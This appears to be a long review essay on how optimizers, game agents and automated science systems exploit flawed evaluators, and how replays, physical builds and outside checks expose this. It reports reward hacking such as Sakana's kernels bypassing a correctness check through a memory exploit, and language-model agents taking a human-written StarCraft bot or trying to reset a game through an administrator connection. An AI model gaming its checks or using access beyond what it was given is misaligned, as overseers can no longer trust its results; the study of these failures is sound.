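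Later, the seekers dragged a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders also found a bug, which let them get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at the right angle.

Ramps and surfing on boxes both got the seekers over walls, so researchers could not tell the two strategies apart by score. They could instead correct the simulator so that agents had to push against whatever they were standing on. Ramps would still work, but a box would no longer carry an agent standing on it.

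In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small battle in the game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in early experiments and the team thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run their units out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought quite competently, so the agents won battles without having learned to fight. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in.

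In CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned earlier, the program awarded every point correctly, so the agent's high score did not come from a bug. OpenAI researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that it reflected progress toward finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average. It departed only from the custom of playing a racing game to win the race.

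### TD-Gammon's opening moves

In backgammon, a program's unusual moves turned out to be better than the experts' own. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, by having it play itself. After an opening roll of 4 and 1, experts usually "slotted", leaving a single checker on a valuable point in the hope of covering it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers, which was less risky.

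Experts compared the moves by rollout. They had the game played to the end thousands of times from the position after each move, with new dice rolls each time, and averaged the results. Splitting did better, and top players largely stopped slotting with this roll.

A rollout needs many games because luck has a large effect on each one. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of one point, playing out each of two moves 10,000 times gives a standard error of about 0.014 points in the difference between their averages. A rollout can also be biased if the program used to play the games handles the positions after one move better than those after the other. But the rules of backgammon determine who wins each game, so the result doesn't depend only on the program's estimate of its own move.

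### Replaying a run on the original console

Makers of tool-assisted speedruns have a direct test for emulator faults. They use an emulator to slow down and rewind a game while they build a list of button presses that finishes it as fast as possible. A replay device can then send the same button presses to a real console. If the run still works, every trick and glitch in it is possible in the real game, and TASVideos, a website that publishes these runs, calls it console verified.

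The site's rules forbid techniques that work only because of emulation bugs. In *Console De-Verified*, a thread on the site's forum, Alyosha describes a Wario Land II run that finished a level in the emulator by taking the character out of bounds. On a console, the run went wrong out of bounds and never finished the level. The emulator had mishandled an attempt to read video memory at the exact moment the graphics hardware released it.

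A replay can fail even when the run didn't exploit the emulator. Another member's run worked on a console only after he used a different cartridge to fill the console's memory with particular values, because the game based its random numbers on whatever the memory contained at the start. In another game, the same button presses completed a level on the console but not in the emulator. Small timing differences can also make a replay fail, so members try to find the cause of each failure.

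Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report replaying the Q*bert bug on a console. In an AtariAge forum thread started by LS650 (2018), another hobbyist wondered whether a human player could reproduce it on real hardware. A replay test would need only the button presses from one of the eight high-scoring games and a console that started in the same state. If the replay worked, the blinking would be a bug in the game itself.

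Testing the strategy in a separately written version of the game could show whether it depends on one programmer's mistake. Jumping off the pyramid should work in any version that awards points and extra lives the same way, but the blinking bug probably would not.

Researchers can also let the game continue to see whether the agent can use what it was rewarded for. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that earned rewards for items it had never made. It clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory too early, which made the item appear without using up any materials. The agent couldn't use these items. For example, it couldn't make a pickaxe with a crafting table it got this way.

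### Other opponents and human players

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the evaluator. A strategy may win because it is strong or because one opponent responds badly to it. Researchers can find out which by testing it against other opponents, preferably ones who have had time to study it.

The poker program Libratus passed a demanding version of this test in 2017. It often bet far more than the money already in the pot, which good players then considered bad play. Each evening, its developers gave its professional opponents a record of every hand it had held that day, including those it would normally have kept hidden. The professionals still lost, so the program was not winning merely by surprise. Noam Brown, who led the project, said that such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

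The evidence is weaker for Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. When it played Germany, it built fleets instead of the usual armies and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, said this worked extremely well, but mainly because most French players didn't see a German fleet as a threat and chose not to attack. Opponents who understood the plan might have attacked. Zijlstra adopted some of the program's other ideas. He found the full opening too risky to use, although he suspected it would improve his average results.

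When strong players adopt a move and win with it, that is good evidence that the move doesn't depend on a quirk of one program. Their first reaction to a move is less reliable, as AlphaGo's Move 37 showed. A move can also be genuine even if people can't use it. Many tool-assisted speedruns, for example, require faster and more precise button presses than any person could manage.

### The strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

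In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The agents could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but they could win only by making legal moves.

The researchers' first successful agent exploited the difference between human and Tromp-Taylor scoring. It left stranded stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing too early. The agent then passed too, ending the game, and the stranded stones prevented KataGo from scoring that territory. The agent won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. Human players would have treated the stranded stones as dead, but KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so passing was a mistake under the rules it had learned. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the agent lost all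 1,000 games.

A second agent won without this trick. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The agent won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needed to beat the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the agent still won 72% of 50 games.

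Wang and colleagues then tested the second agent against other opponents. It lost to amateur players, so it had not become good at Go in general. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a player weaker than an amateur should almost never beat such programs, so both programs probably share some of KataGo's weakness.

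People could also use the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players later used the strategy against several Go programs. These wins rule out a fault in the researchers' software and show that the agent had not just memorized one lucky sequence of moves.

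The strategy is therefore a genuine discovery about how to beat these programs, but an exploit if the games against KataGo were meant to measure skill at Go. The flaw was in using one opponent as the evaluator, not in the rules or the game software.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. This stopped the original agent, but not agents that trained against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and also trained a copy of it over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to train. The next table combines these results with those from Wang and colleagues and from two web pages about the later project, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*. All the attacks in the table use rings.

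| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
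| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched further ahead, but none removed the weakness. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, when it searched 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

KataGo and five other programs with the ring weakness all used convolutional neural networks, according to *Vision transformer*, another page about the project. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program with a different type of network, but the ring attack also beat it. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that shares its blind spots. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as examples of KataGo's imperfections.

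### Recent cases with language-model agents

Current agents can look for help outside the game. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a bot that a person had written. As in the earlier StarCraft case, another program would have done the fighting. Replaying the game or changing the opponent might not reveal this, because the bot could still play well, so researchers would need to check where the agent's code came from.

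In *CausalGame* (2026), agents are supposed to run experiments to work out what causes what in a simulated world. The researchers became suspicious when some reports included things the agents should not have known. One agent had identified a hidden change in the environment from the name of one data field, without using any data it had collected. Some agents also tried to reset the game through an administrator's connection after submitting a wrong answer. The researchers hid the revealing information and blocked access to the administrative functions.

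Speedrunning gives agents a reason to look for shortcuts within the game. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of Super Mario Brothers and 200 attempts to improve it. The model shortened the run by three frames, or about a twentieth of a second. This was a real improvement on the run it received, but not evidence of a new record, because that run dated from 2003 and TASVideos had since marked it obsolete.

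In game testing, finding a bug counts as a discovery. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes agents that found four previously unknown bugs in online role-playing games. One bug let a character pass through walls and floors. Another froze the game when an agent used an on-screen button. An older testing agent had missed this bug because it always used the inventory menu.

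### Separate categories for glitches

Speedrunners avoid much of the argument over whether a glitch is cheating by agreeing on the conditions before they compare times. Fujinuma and colleagues give the example of runs with and without glitches. A player who finds a way through a wall can set a record in the category that allows glitches without affecting records in the other. Some game developers have removed such glitches, while others have deliberately kept them.

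Unlike these categories, console verification shows whether a run works on the real machine, regardless of whether it uses glitches. For example, *Tool Assisted Speedrun Using Game Boy Interface* reports the first complete replay on original hardware of a "glitchless" run of Pokémon Crystal. A run that goes through walls because of a bug in the original game could pass the same test.

Researchers could likewise report one score for anything the game allows and another for play without known bugs. They would still have to decide which techniques to exclude. A ban on bugs would exclude the blinking platforms in Q*bert, but not the trick of jumping off the pyramid for extra lives. To exclude that too, they would need a category that requires completing levels.

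## Building the design and testing it in the physical world

Engineers can check a design from a simulated search by building it and measuring what it does, much as replaying a speedrun on a real console shows whether its tricks depend on the emulator. They call the difference between the design's simulated and real performance the reality gap. A physical test isn't affected by the simulator's errors about physics, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers can usually build only a few designs.

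Before building anything, researchers should stop the search and write down what the simulator predicts for each chosen design and how large a shortfall they will accept. They should then build several copies of each design, because any one copy may have a manufacturing fault, and measure the quantity the simulator scored.

Testing a conventional design as well helps researchers see whether the simulator overestimates the performance of all designs or only the optimizer's best one. An ordinary solution is also a useful comparison in a perturbation test.

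### Lipson and Pollack's printed robots

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simple crawling robots. Each robot consisted of bars, joints, motors that changed the length of some bars, and a small neural network that drove the motors. Its score was the distance it moved during 12 cycles of the network. The simulator modeled only slow movements, ignoring momentum and treating the robot as balanced at every instant, because such movements are easier to reproduce in reality.

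After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers chose some of the winning robots, printed their bodies in plastic and snapped in the motors. They had built three by the time they published. The real distances in the table are adjusted for size because the printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones.

| Robot | Simulated distance | Real distance | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 100% |
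| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

The robot with the lowest simulated score of the three traveled farthest in reality. The pusher traveled 39% less far than the tetrahedron, although it had been expected to travel more than twice as far.

Lipson and Pollack still considered the transfer a success, because all three robots moved by the same mechanical principles as in the simulation. The arrow and the pusher fell short of their simulated performance because their limbs slipped on the floor, showing that the simulator's model of friction was unrealistic. Their ways of moving were genuine, but much of their scores came from this flaw in the simulator. A test that recorded only whether each robot moved forward would have missed the flaw.

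### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Jean-Baptiste Mouret, Sylvain Koos and Stéphane Doncieux measured the reality gap much more thoroughly with a four-legged robot. Two numbers determined its gait, and its score was the distance it walked in 10 seconds. The best gaits from ten simulated searches averaged 1,294 millimeters in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimeters, so some gaits probably transferred well while others hardly moved the robot.

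With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The maps agreed in one region, where many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters on both. The simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, such as those that depended on exactly how the feet slipped.

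Nobody can run thousands of real trials for every design problem, so the researchers developed the transferability approach, which uses about ten. It works as follows:

1. The search runs in simulation with 40 gaits per generation.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the others. They measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
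3. A simple model uses these measurements to predict the mismatch for every other gait.
4. The search favors gaits that travel far in simulation and have a low predicted mismatch.
5. After 200 generations, the researchers choose the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those whose predicted mismatch is acceptable.

The model predicts a gait's mismatch by averaging the measured ones, giving more weight to gaits that behave similarly in simulation. If *t*<sub>i</sub> is the mismatch measured for gait *i*, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is how much that gait differs from the new one, a typical version of the formula is

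Σ(*t*<sub>i</sub>/*d*<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ(1/*d*<sub>i</sub>²).

Suppose two tested gaits had mismatches of 10 and 100, and a new gait differs from the first by 1 and from the second by 3. Its predicted mismatch is (10 + 11.1)/(1 + 0.11) = 19, which is close to the first gait's because the new gait is more similar to it.

With the chosen gaits, the real robot walked about as far as the simulated one, and farther than it did with gaits from any other method in the comparison. One of those methods searched directly on the robot, using 20 real trials. Another took the best gait from simulation and adjusted it in ten further steps on the robot. Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is easier than learning how a robot moves, because a simple rule, such as distrusting very fast gaits, may be enough.

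The approach never found the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimeters. It avoids any gait that the simulator predicts badly, even one that would work better in reality than in simulation. It is also least informative about gaits that are very different from everything tested, because the measurements then all get similar weights and the prediction is close to their average. Researchers have to run such a gait on the robot to find out whether it works.

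### The antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three small satellites. A contractor designed an antenna for them by conventional methods, while another team independently evolved one. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the requirements. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from vertical, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions (0 decibels). The antenna also had to reflect little of the transmitter's signal. Its voltage standing wave ratio, the usual measure of this reflection, could not exceed 1.2 when transmitting or 1.5 when receiving, where 1 means no reflection.

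The team tried to prevent a reality gap during the search. They simulated each antenna several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. One of the two search programs also used a target of 0.5 decibels instead of 0, to allow for simulation errors. To save time, the team first simulated the antennas on an infinite metal surface, then simulated the designs again on a surface the shape and size of the satellite's top.

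Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each search program and tested both. The published measurements are for one with four branching arms, and were made in a chamber designed to absorb stray reflections. They state that this antenna met all the requirements, but its measured standing wave ratio was slightly above the limit. They blamed a mismatch with the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they corrected this. They may well have been right, but confirming it needed another measurement.

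The antenna was being tested for flight when the mission's planned orbit changed. The satellites would now fly much closer to Earth, and the antenna also had to send some signal within 40 degrees of vertical. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the four-armed antenna could not do this because its symmetry prevented it from sending any signal straight up. Its chamber results were still correct, but the tests had evaluated it for the old orbit.

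The team changed the search to look for antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because branching antennas had proved difficult to build precisely enough. In less than a month they had a new antenna, and chamber tests confirmed that it met the new requirements. On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that NASA launched the satellites on March 22, 2006. The antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The main evidence that it worked well is the chamber measurements, since the launch shows little about its performance.

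### Organisms built from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used a simulated search to design living machines, less than a millimeter long, out of frog cells. The designs combined passive skin cells with heart muscle cells, which contract by themselves. One goal was for the machines to travel as far as possible along the bottom of a dish.

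The search first produced fast designs that bounded, spending an average of 47% of each cycle completely off the ground. Real organisms could not move like this, because they were heavier than water and always rested partly on the dish. The researchers had simulated the designs on land and let the search time every contraction precisely. After they added water to the simulation and randomized the timing, the new designs touched the ground 93% of the time.

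The researchers ran 100 separate searches and ranked the best designs by how well they kept moving when the timing of their muscles changed. They then rejected designs that were more than half muscle or had notches too narrow to build. Notches narrower than about 100 micrometers tended to close up in living tissue.

For the main test, the researchers chose one design and built six copies by hand from frog embryo tissue. They observed the copies in 27 ten-minute runs and compared these with 25 simulated runs. The copies moved in the predicted direction more consistently than chance would explain. However, matching direction is a looser test than matching distance, and the 27 runs were not independent because they reused the same six copies.

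The organisms might have moved for reasons unrelated to the design. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can push an organism through water, so the researchers blocked their growth. They also turned all six organisms upside down and watched another 22 runs, which changed the parts touching the bottom but kept the cells and the dish the same. Turning the design over greatly reduced the distance traveled, both in simulation and in the real organisms. It should have made little difference if a current had been carrying them, or if any lump of beating muscle would have moved.

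This is good evidence that this design's shape produced its movement. Kriegman and colleagues claim success for "at least one design," and testing one design can't show what share of the others would have worked.

### Proteins optimized against a structure predictor

In protein design, a trained model often replaces the physics simulator. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the program AlphaFold2 predicts the shape a chain will fold into and gives a confidence score for the prediction. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) started from random chains and changed them step by step until AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence that several identical copies would join into a ring.

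Researchers chose 150 high-scoring designs, including some single proteins, and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were even slightly soluble, none had both the right number of copies of the protein and the expected kind of structure.

The researchers suspected that the search had exploited AlphaFold2 by finding chains that scored highly but could not behave like real proteins. They kept the predicted shapes, discarded the chains, and used a different model, ProteinMPNN, to generate new chains for the same shapes. ProteinMPNN generates a chain to fit a given shape, without hundreds of steps to raise AlphaFold2's score. The researchers still used AlphaFold2 to choose among the 24 to 48 new chains for each shape, but this gave far fewer chances to exploit it than the original search had.

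| Laboratory result for the redesigned proteins | Number out of 96 |
| --- | --- |
| Bacteria produced large amounts | 71 |
| The assembly appeared to be the right size | 50 |
| A more precise measurement confirmed the number of copies | At least 21 |

They also tried to crystallize 19 of the designs to find the positions of their atoms. They succeeded with seven, and all seven closely matched the predicted shapes.

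Most of the original shapes were therefore probably sound, and the exploit was in the chains. If the researchers had stopped after the first 150 failures, they would have wrongly rejected the shapes too. They could have detected the problem before going to the laboratory by using another structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2. Its predictions for most of the original chains had low confidence, but it predicted the right shape for almost all the redesigned ones.

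Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, rescued other failed designs in the same way. In one case, they wanted a protein that would attach to part of the human protein Grb2. The original designs from the older program Rosetta did not attach, but a redesigned protein attached strongly. When the researchers changed single amino acids that the design needed for attachment, the attachment signal disappeared. Like turning over the frog-cell organisms, this test showed that the design worked for the predicted reason.

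A second model can't fix a design whose shape is impossible. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* (2025) describes a search for proteins that coil like a spring. AlphaFold2 gave one family of designs high confidence scores, but they failed in the laboratory, perhaps because no protein chain can fold into those shapes. The search had found some of them within five generations, much faster than it found the other families. The researchers first took this speed as a good sign but later suspected it was a warning.

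### How much a failed build should count

A design can fail because the builders made a mistake or because the method of building doesn't suit it, as with the branching antennas and the narrow notches in frog tissue. Suppose that a sound design works with probability *q* when someone builds it, and that an exploit never works. After *k* independent failures, the odds that the design is sound have been multiplied by

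(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A single failure cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were if *q* is 0.9, but only to 78% if *q* is 0.22, which is about the share of redesigned proteins with a confirmed number of copies. At 0.22, ten failures cut the odds to 8% of their original value.

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a sound design works with probability *q* = 0.22, and 1% of unsound designs appear to work because of a measurement error, one success multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 22.

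The formula for failures assumes that each build fails independently, but a bad batch of chemicals can ruin every copy at once. Researchers can check for this by making the new design alongside something already known to work. In the protein experiment, the redesigned chains served this purpose. The same kind of bacteria produced most of them in large amounts, so a general problem with the bacteria is unlikely to explain the earlier failures.

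### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Many protein designers now work on binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. *SeedProteo* (2025), *Latent-X* (2025), *PXDesign* and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* each introduce a design model and report recent laboratory results. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports on a 2026 test of two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

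| Source | Share of tested designs that attached | Targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SeedProteo* | 70–80% | Two |
| *Latent-X*, ring-shaped peptides | Over 90% | Every target tested |
| *PXDesign* | 17–82% | Six of seven |
| NVIDIA | 63.5% | One, called PDGFR |
| eWeek, Claude models | 27% (354 of 1,320) | Hits on 14 of 15 |

eWeek gives 10% to 15% as the typical rate in industry, so all of these results are good. They don't show which method is best, because the targets differ in difficulty and the studies differ in what they count as a success. *PXDesign*, for example, counted only designs that attached tightly, and its range leaves out the seventh target. A target can also be easier if people have already designed binders for it. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, explains that Anthropic chose targets from the laboratory's earlier public competitions and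 benchmark.

The rates also apply only to designs that researchers chose to test, usually after a computer had rejected many others. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several structure predictors on a large set of laboratory results. They found that a design method's apparent success depends substantially on which predictor checks the designs. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested binders, notes that researchers still choose designs by rules of thumb.

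High confidence from one predictor is not enough to show that a design will work. *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery* (2026) describes new versions of three proteins from a malaria parasite. AlphaFold2 gave high confidence scores to every version, including those that later performed poorly in the laboratory.

Comparable rates for evolved robots are much harder to find. The International Society for Artificial Life's *Evolutionary robotics* still calls it "notoriously challenging" to get robots evolved in a computer to work in the real world, though it adds that there has been progress.

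### The oscillator that was a radio

An optimizer can also exploit a physical test. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe evolving circuits on real transistors, so there were no simulator errors to exploit. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily repeating signal. One evolved circuit instead worked as a radio receiver, and its repeating signal came from nearby computers.

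A receiver also needs an antenna, and nobody had deliberately supplied one. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that the researchers found the antenna, a long metal track on the circuit board, only after exhaustive testing.

The evaluator measured the circuit's output, which doesn't reveal where a signal comes from. Repeating the measurement in the same room would have given the same result, and even a second copy of the circuit might have worked there. Researchers could expose the exploit by switching off the computers or putting the circuit in a metal box that blocks radio waves, since a true oscillator would keep running. Reading the circuit's wiring would have been less reliable, because Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining even the evolved circuits that worked as intended.

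The circuit was useless as an oscillator but interesting to anyone studying how new senses evolve, which became the subject of the paper.

A laboratory test of a protein has a similar weakness. If the test measures only whether a protein attaches to its target, a protein that sticks to almost everything will pass. NVIDIA tested designs for 127 targets against all of the targets. It found designs that attached to their intended target for 115 of them, but it also found unintended attachments for all 127. Researchers who want a protein that attaches to only one target therefore have to test it against others too.

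## Scientific claims later traced to flawed evaluation or known results

Researchers sometimes announce a result before anyone outside the project has checked it. The result may be wrong, correct but already known, or correct and new but less important than claimed. Better testing can expose a wrong result, but finding the other two faults requires comparing the result with earlier work or reading exactly what it covers.

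### Sakana's GPU kernels

On February 20, 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote GPU kernels and improved them by evolution. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 neural network tasks. They reported that 186 of the kernels were at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions. The median speedup among those 186 was 1.52, and some operations ran at least 50 times as fast.

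Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm the largest speedups, and Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding that some of them were bogus. Within four days, Sakana admitted in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

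Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains one such exploit, in which a kernel that does nothing passes the correctness test. The test program first runs the reference version, which leaves the correct answer in memory. The empty kernel can then receive the same piece of memory for its output, and the test program finds the correct answer there. Testing an empty kernel before the search began would have exposed the flaw.

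Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the company's AI CUDA Engineer had "cheated" and that the real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. In September 2025, the company published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, by Lange, Sun and colleagues. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Individual exploits had produced false speedups of 50x to 120x.

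The researchers also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input and measures its speed in several ways. Their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when computing a network's output, with smaller gains for the calculations used in training. Some of these gains shrank on input sizes that the search had not used.

The original kernels are still in Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. To compare their own kernels with the archive, Hari and colleagues had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of their 59 problems and, if it was an exploit or merely called PyTorch, move on to the next fastest.

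### The A-Lab's compounds

In November 2023, a group at Berkeley described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in which robots mix and heat powders and software identifies the products. The group reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human intervention.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the A-Lab's 43 materials was new. The A-Lab had identified its products by x-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters x-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Leeman and colleagues compared the products' patterns with those of known compounds and found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products the A-Lab had classed as full successes.

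| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The proposed structure fit the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The group had replaced the predicted structure with another to fit the pattern | 8 |
| The product was probably a known disordered compound | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already in the database | 3 |

Most of the dispute is about disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's targets came from a database of calculated structures that contains only ordered crystals. The group treated a target as new if it was missing from the main database of known crystals. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal could therefore count as new, even if the laboratory then made the known disordered form.

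One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how to tell the two apart. The ordered structure should produce a diffraction peak near 21.1 degrees, but the A-Lab's sample had no peak there. Its pattern fit a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and the width of a mixture falls between them in proportion to its composition. The sample measured 4.203, so nickel's share of the metal atoms should be about

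(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26,

which is close to the quarter in the recipe.

X-ray diffraction can't always show whether a compound is a new, ordered material or a known, disordered one. Five of the claimed compounds were lead-antimony oxides whose disordered versions chemists had reported in the 1980s. In some of these, the elements scatter x-rays so similarly that ordering would be very hard to detect.

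The A-Lab group replied in a formal correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction* (2026), explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials" and removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the remaining 40 successes and finding four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 products as in the table.)

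The A-Lab team no longer claims that the materials were new, but it still maintains that the lab usually identified its products correctly, which Leeman and colleagues deny. They may disagree partly about what counts as success. A disordered version of the target has the right elements in roughly the right structure, so it counts as a success unless the goal was the ordered crystal.

### Crystals predicted by GNoME and MatterGen

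Google DeepMind's GNoME, which helped identify the A-Lab's targets, predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the claim in 2024 and called the work an exciting advance, but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They thought the crystals should be called "compounds" rather than "materials", since nobody had shown that they had any use.

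GNoME's developers had reported that other laboratories had made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that many predictions are credible, but it doesn't show that the compounds are useful, and the laboratories made them without GNoME. Leeman and colleagues, who looked at only a small fraction of the database, noticed the same confusion between ordered and disordered crystals.

A similar confusion arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. To demonstrate it, the developers made one of the compounds it predicted, a tantalum chromium oxide, and reported that the product was a disordered version of the predicted structure. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the product matched a compound first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference data the developers had used to check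 whether predictions were new.

The two structures look different when drawn only because the published descriptions orient them differently. After a quarter turn, the positions of the oxygen atoms match within measurement error. The dimensions of the repeating unit differ by no more than 0.6%.

The proportions of the metals were also disputed. Tantalum makes up half of the metal atoms in the known compound but was supposed to make up a third in the new one. The developers' analysis had confirmed one third, but they had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt calculated 43%, closer to the known compound than to the prediction. Juelsholt cautioned that this figure could also be wrong, because the developers had not described their instrument.

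Nobody had reported a compound with exactly one third tantalum, and chemists disagree about whether a new proportion within a known series counts as a new material. Juelsholt would count it if the proportion gave the material better properties. MatterGen's compound was supposed to be exceptionally hard, but the known one resists compression better, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

### The announcement about Erdős problems

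In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems, but it had only found existing solutions. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks more than 1,000 questions left by Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

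Sellke's post described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." Fortune (2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation." Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem.

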